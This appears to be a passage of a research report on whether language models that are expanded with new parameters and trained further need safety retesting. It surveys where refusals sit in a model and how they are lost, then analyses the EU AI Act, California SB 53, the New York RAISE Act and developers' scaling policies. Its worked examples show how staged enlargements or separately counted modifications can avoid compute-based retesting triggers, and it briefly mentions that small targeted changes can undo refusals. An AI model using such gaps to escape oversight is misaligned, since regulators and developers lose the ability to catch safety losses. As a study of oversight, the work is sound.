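How abrupt a change looks also depends on how often someone tests. The deepened model in SCALE's experiments lost most of its accuracy on the old task within 200 steps. A developer who tested every 1,000 steps would see a sudden drop, while one who tested every ten steps would see a steep but continuous fall and could stop the training partway. Thomson's published safety scores cover three versions of the model, which is enough to show a large change but not when it occurred within a stage.

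### No direct safety test of an expanded model

A limited search found no studies that test refusals or dangerous capabilities before and after adding parameters to a model, though unpublished or obscure work may exist. None of the papers on growing models discussed so far includes such a test, and the studies of safety loss concern models of fixed size.

The fixed-size studies do suggest where an expansion could cause trouble. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used two pairs of models, each with a model that had little safety training and a version of it that had more. The researchers copied groups of parameters from the safer model into the other to find which groups were responsible for the refusals. Within the feed-forward layers, the block from layer 8 to layer 11 was chosen first in all six searches. The researchers suggest this concentration could help explain why small, targeted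 changes to a model can undo its refusals.

This block lies above the six bottom layers. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing those six layers protected refusals. A developer who adds parameters to a frozen base model should therefore check them in both regions. The evidence for the higher block comes from only two model pairs, of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

A researcher could look for the cause of a lost refusal by resetting the added parameters to their starting values one block at a time and rerunning a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. If resetting one block restored the lost refusals, that block would be the likely cause. The drift between runs would show whether the reset had changed anything else.

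## Rules on when a further-trained model must be tested again

Most current rules use compute to decide which models need safety testing. They usually measure cumulative training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model over all its stages. A regulator could not have learned from that total that Thomson's refusals weakened during the training stage that used the least compute. Under these rules, whether a model that has grown needs testing depends on whether the larger model counts as a new one and whether the smaller model's compute still counts.

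### One model for its whole life

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also add a model because of its abilities or impact. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

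The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and any further development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The guidelines do not mention adding parameters, but a provider that enlarges its own model and trains it further would seem to still have the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that a provider's own further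 training never creates a new model.

A provider still has to test an expanded model that counts as the same model. The Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. An expansion could reasonably count as a key decision, but the guidelines don't list such decisions, so the provider has to judge. Treating the expanded model as the same model may also help providers of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines extend this to the model's entire lifecycle. An older model expanded in 2026 would apparently keep the later deadline.

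The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release, through which a provider would notice a change caused by further training.

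### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. The annex to the guidelines gives examples.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Training of earlier models whose weights the provider merges or uses as a starting point | Training of a teacher model used in distillation |
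| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| | Experiments that only taught the developers something |

The entry on reused weights covers most of the methods in the earlier sections. Net2Net, OpenAI's surgery, LOIRE and SCALE all start the larger network from the smaller one's weights, so the compute used to train the smaller one counts.

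The rules treat distillation differently from copying weights, which leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a small model, then uses it as the teacher for a large model trained from random weights. The compute used to train the small model need not count toward the large model's total, but all of it would have counted if the developer had copied the small model's weights into the large one.

The total can also be higher for the weaker of two models. Under these rules, OpenAI Five's total would include its whole ten-month run, because surgery carried the weights forward. That is about five times the total for Rerun, the stronger agent, which was trained from scratch.

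For a dense transformer, the guidelines suggest an approximate formula,

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Applied to Tele-FLM-1T, it gives about 6.2 × 10²³ operations for the stage at 52 billion parameters, 1.8 × 10²³ at 102 billion and 0.9 × 10²³ at 1 trillion. The final expansion made the model ten times larger but added only a little over a tenth to its cumulative compute. A provider may also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Either way, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

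### Three small enlargements

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, then enlarges it three times as new data arrive and spends 1 × 10²⁴ operations on training after each expansion.

| Stage | Compute in this stage (× 10²⁴) | Total, counting the original model (× 10²⁴) | Total, counting only the enlargements (× 10²⁴) | Above 10²⁵ on the full count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 8 | 8 | – | No |
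| First enlargement | 1 | 9 | 1 | No |
| Second enlargement | 1 | 10 | 2 | No, exactly equal |
| Third enlargement | 1 | 11 | 3 | Yes |

The total must exceed 10²⁵ operations to meet the Act's threshold, so the model meets it with the first operation of the third enlargement. Because no enlargement uses more than a tenth of the threshold, no version would come near it if each counted as a new model with a fresh total. The Commission's rule on reused weights prevents that, so the third version falls into the class with the heaviest duties.

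When the developer must notify the Commission depends on its plans. The Act requires notice no later than two weeks after the threshold is met or it becomes known that it will be met. A developer that planned all three enlargements from the start would have to give notice before the original training began, because its estimate would already be 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer that decided on each enlargement separately would have to give notice within two weeks of committing to the third.

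The error margin matters because the totals are close to the threshold. If the estimate after the first enlargement is 9 × 10²⁴ with an error of 30%, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 11.7 × 10²⁴. The model could therefore have crossed the threshold two stages earlier than the table shows, while its developer believed in good faith that it had not.

### When another company does the enlarging

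The European Commission treats a company that modifies another provider's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, with most fine-tuning expected to fall below this threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification and include documenting the changes and the new data.

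In the example, a third of the original compute is about 2.7 × 10²⁴. Each of the three enlargements uses 1 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold, but together they use 3 × 10²⁴, which is above it. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and do not specify whether successive modifications by one company are added together. If they are, the company becomes a provider during the third enlargement. If each enlargement is instead compared with the version it started from, the shares are an eighth, a ninth and a tenth, and the company does not become a provider.

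Under the second reading, it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission about the third version. That version contains weights that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the company that enlarged it would not be its provider, and the original provider did not do the work. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Thomson Reuters's four training stages used about 4.6 × 10²³ operations in all, about a seventh of the higher threshold and about 14 times the lower one. If these thresholds applied, Thomson Reuters would become a provider only if the Qwen model it started from was not classed as having systemic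 risk.

The realignment that produced Snowdon used 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations by the published figure, about a 65th of the lower substitute threshold. A company that released Snowdon on its own would not have become a provider through that training, even though the failure rate on the adversarial safety test had risen fivefold.

The Commission justifies the test on the grounds that a modification of that size is expected to change a model significantly. That is plausible, but smaller modifications can also do so. The *LLaMA Pro* expansion used 80 billion tokens of training and more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems. By the formula, that training would have taken about 4 × 10²¹ operations even if it had updated every parameter in the enlarged model. Meta trained the original model on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8.4 × 10²² operations, so the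 expansion used less than 5% of the original compute. The Commission calls the test forward-looking because few modifications meet it today.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law applies to frontier models, which the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

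The example model's final total is 11% of this threshold. A model trained with ten times as much computation, 8 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 1 × 10²⁵ in each of three enlargements, would become a frontier model during the third enlargement, but only because the original training counts toward the total.

Once a model has passed the compute threshold, compute no longer determines when the developer must report on it again. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The statute gives no numerical definition of a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to count. This lets a developer base the decision on measured behaviour, but it also lets the developer set a standard that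 its own updates rarely meet. Outsiders can at least read the standard and compare it with what the developer does. The California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that an earlier state law already requires developers to post documentation about training data before releasing a generative system and again before each substantial modification.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but also required that the compute cost more than $100 million. This cost condition could exclude a model that was grown cheaply. As first passed, the act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, which would have closed the gap in the EU's count for teacher models that are themselves above the threshold. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect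 in January 2027.

### The developers' own triggers

The large AI companies have also written their own rules, and the first versions were more precise about retesting than the laws are. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed without improvements in training technique, so it rises when a developer finds a more efficient method, even if the number of operations does not. By this measure, StackLLM's speedup made each of its operations worth about one and a half ordinary ones.

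The October 2024 version kept the fourfold increase and replaced the three months with six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Its baseline was the last model to receive a full assessment, not simply the previous version, so small increases add up until they trigger a test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

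| Trigger | Increase in effective compute | How much each operation in the enlargements must be worth to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 2.7 ordinary operations |
| Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 | 4 times | 8 ordinary operations |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 13.3 ordinary operations |

The last column applies to the example model. Its raw compute rises from 8 × 10²⁴ to 11 × 10²⁴ operations, an increase of 38%. To double its effective compute, the 3 × 10²⁴ operations spent on enlargement would have to count as 8 × 10²⁴, or about 2.7 each. That is well above StackLLM's figure, so probably none of the compute triggers would have fired. The time limits would have, which makes them the stronger safeguard for a model that grows in small steps. If the three enlargements took a year in all, a six-month limit would have required two tests and a three-month limit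 four.

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 version applied to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability, and covered incremental updates only if they brought unexpectedly large gains. In later versions, Google DeepMind committed to regularly testing its most powerful models and any model that showed an exceptional jump in ability. Anthropic's version 3.0, in force since February 2026, is a comprehensive rewrite built around published risk reports.

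These newer rules fit the evidence on growth better in one respect, because they depend on what a model can do rather than how many operations produced it. But a trigger based on gains in ability would miss a loss of safety. Snowdon's overall average had barely changed, so its abilities would not have prompted a full assessment. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a gain was "unexpectedly" large than whether compute had doubled.

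In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The proposal ties the test to the decision to continue training instead of to a quantity. For a model that grows, a natural time to make the case would be after the model is expanded and before it is trained on new data, when the developer can still easily go back to the smaller model.

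### Compute or measured change

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts. Companies reserve chips months ahead, which is why the EU can ask for notice before a model exists. The Commission points out that compute also combines model size and the amount of data in a single number, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. Nobody has to agree on a set of tests first, and a model cannot lower its compute by performing badly on purpose.

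The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and growing models makes that proxy less reliable. Developers grow models partly to get the same quality with less compute, so as the methods improve, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold to account for this progress, but adjustments take time, and a single threshold still has to cover every training method.

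Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that compute and data explain less and less of what a model can do. They cite a model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models when it used more computation per question, and research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They also expect continual learning to make testing before release less reliable. A model that keeps learning could become unsafe if a malicious user feeds it harmful data or if new training accidentally erases its safety training. They propose monitoring after release as one remedy, in addition to tests of the model.

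A rule could instead require retesting based on measured change. After each update, the developer would run a fixed set of prompts through the new version and the last fully tested one. If the results differed by more than a set margin, for example in refusal rates, scores on tests of dangerous abilities or the drift measure of Abbas and colleagues, the developer would repeat the full assessment. This would catch a change that takes little compute but has large effects, such as Thomson's realignment, provided the prompts cover the behaviour that changed.

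Whether a series of small changes triggers a new assessment depends on which earlier version is the baseline. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points on the rate of unsafe answers, and each of ten updates raises that rate by 1 point. A developer who compares each version with the one before would never repeat the assessment, although the rate rises by 10 points in total. If the baseline is instead the last fully tested version, the second update reaches the margin. Comparing only with the previous version misses cumulative change in the same way as counting each enlargement's compute separately.

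The test set also has to be large enough to detect small changes. If the true rate of unsafe answers rises from 4% to 6%, a comparison on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point, so the rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 prompts the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the developer would often miss the rise. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces the noise, but it does not help detect an ability that training has hidden and later training could bring back, as in the biography experiments of Palit and colleagues.

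A developer can measure a change in capability only after the training is done, so measured change cannot replace compute as a basis for advance notice. It also depends on the developer's choice of tests. Rules can use both kinds of trigger. Compute and elapsed time can set the longest permitted gap between full assessments, and measured change can bring the next one forward.

An expansion could itself trigger retesting, since a developer that plans to add parameters knows the date in advance. None of the legal definitions above mentions expansion. The rule would be simple to apply to LOIRE's four scheduled expansions, but much harder to apply to a system like SoftModel, which expands many times in a single run, at times no person chose.
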